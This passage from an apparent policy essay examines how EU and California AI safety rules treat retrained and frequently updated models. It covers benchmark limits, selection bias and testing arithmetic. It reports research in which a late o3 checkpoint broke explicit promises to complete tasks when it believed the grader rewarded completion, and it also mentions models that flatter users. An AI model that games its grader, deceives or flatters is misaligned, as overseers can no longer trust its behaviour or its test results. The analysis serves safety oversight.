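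Under the Code, developers can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Here, a reference model is an earlier model that serves as the standard for comparison. It must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a given risk if

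- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- the developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the risk report updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

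Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to compare what two models can do. For example, a new model that has no more knowledge of biology than the old one is unlikely to give more help with a biological weapon. But benchmark scores are a poor way to detect the changes retraining can cause, because two models with equal scores can differ in how often they deceive or flatter users. The Code's last condition covers such tendencies, but only if the developer knows they have changed.

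The Code also tells developers to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. It does not mention run-to-run variance, but a developer could include it in this margin. Its definition of reproducibility concerns getting consistent results from evaluations, not from repeated training runs.

#### Updates to a released model

Developers must also update a model's risk report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for its release. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training as one thing that could do this. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. The Code also requires lighter tests at chosen points during the model's life.

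Whether an update triggers a full assessment therefore depends partly on what the developer expects it to do. OpenAI expected its April 2025 change to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a similar update might not trigger a full assessment. Flattery might also fall outside the Code, which lists four specific systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

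The European Commission (2025) counts everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life. If a developer trains two policies from one pretrained model with different reward models, they would therefore be versions of the same model. The second policy is still subject to assessment, because the duty to assess risks continues throughout the model's life. But the legal category of "model" is much broader than the fixed set of weights that a developer tests.

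Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines generally presume a significant change only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few current modifications do. Fine-tuning with much less compute can still change behaviour substantially. The blog describes cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities.

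The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Because the law sets no threshold, two companies could treat the same kind of retraining differently.

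### "We release a model, not a recipe"

Developers can reply that instability between runs doesn't matter to users, who interact with one particular model. If developers test that model thoroughly and keep its weights fixed, it makes no difference that another seed would have produced a worse one. They can also benefit from the variation by training several models and releasing the best.

Even if every model is tested, the training recipe still matters, because tests miss some bad models and a pass is less reassuring when the recipe produces more of them. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of bad models and never rejects a good one. If 10 percent of a recipe's models are bad, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being bad. If half are bad, the chance is about 17 percent.

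Choosing the best of several models also makes that model's test results look too good. Suppose ten models all flatter users in 5 percent of responses, and the developer measures each rate from 1,000 responses. The lowest measured rate will be about 3.9 percent on average, by chance. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen model again on new prompts.

Some differences may not appear in ordinary tests. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever it believes will be rewarded behave identically as long as both aims call for the same actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its responses. They took an early and a late version from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety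 training, and fine-tuned copies of each on documents claiming that the grader rewarded either completing tasks or being honest. They then measured how often the model completed a task by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. Although both came from the same training run, tests of the early version would have poorly predicted how the late one behaved.

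Jose and Stastny's experiment gives another reason not to rely on tests run before an update. The model they trained on documents expressed the intended belief about reward hacking even when they argued with it or gave it adversarial prompts. But during the next stage of training, it became more misaligned than the model that had not been trained on the documents.

#### Frequent updates

The reply also weakens as updates become more frequent, because each update produces a new model. Suppose 5 percent of updates introduce a serious fault and tests catch 80 percent of those. Each update then has a 1 percent chance of reaching users with a serious fault. If updates are independent, the chance that this happens at least once is 11 percent after 12 updates and 39 percent after 50.

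Thorough testing may not fit between updates. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, while Cursor has updated its coding model as often as every five hours. A developer on that schedule has to rely on faster tests and on evidence that the new model behaves like an earlier, thoroughly tested one.

A developer can limit how much a new model's behaviour could differ from a tested model's by comparing the two directly. The developer samples responses from the new model and calculates how likely each one is under both models to estimate the new model's KL divergence D from the tested model. The total variation distance between the models is at most √(D/2), regardless of how the reward or the seed changed. If D is 0.02, the frequency of any behaviour on those prompts can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. But a behaviour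 that used to appear in one response in 10,000 could now appear in about one in 160, so the developer would still need to test separately for rare, serious harms.
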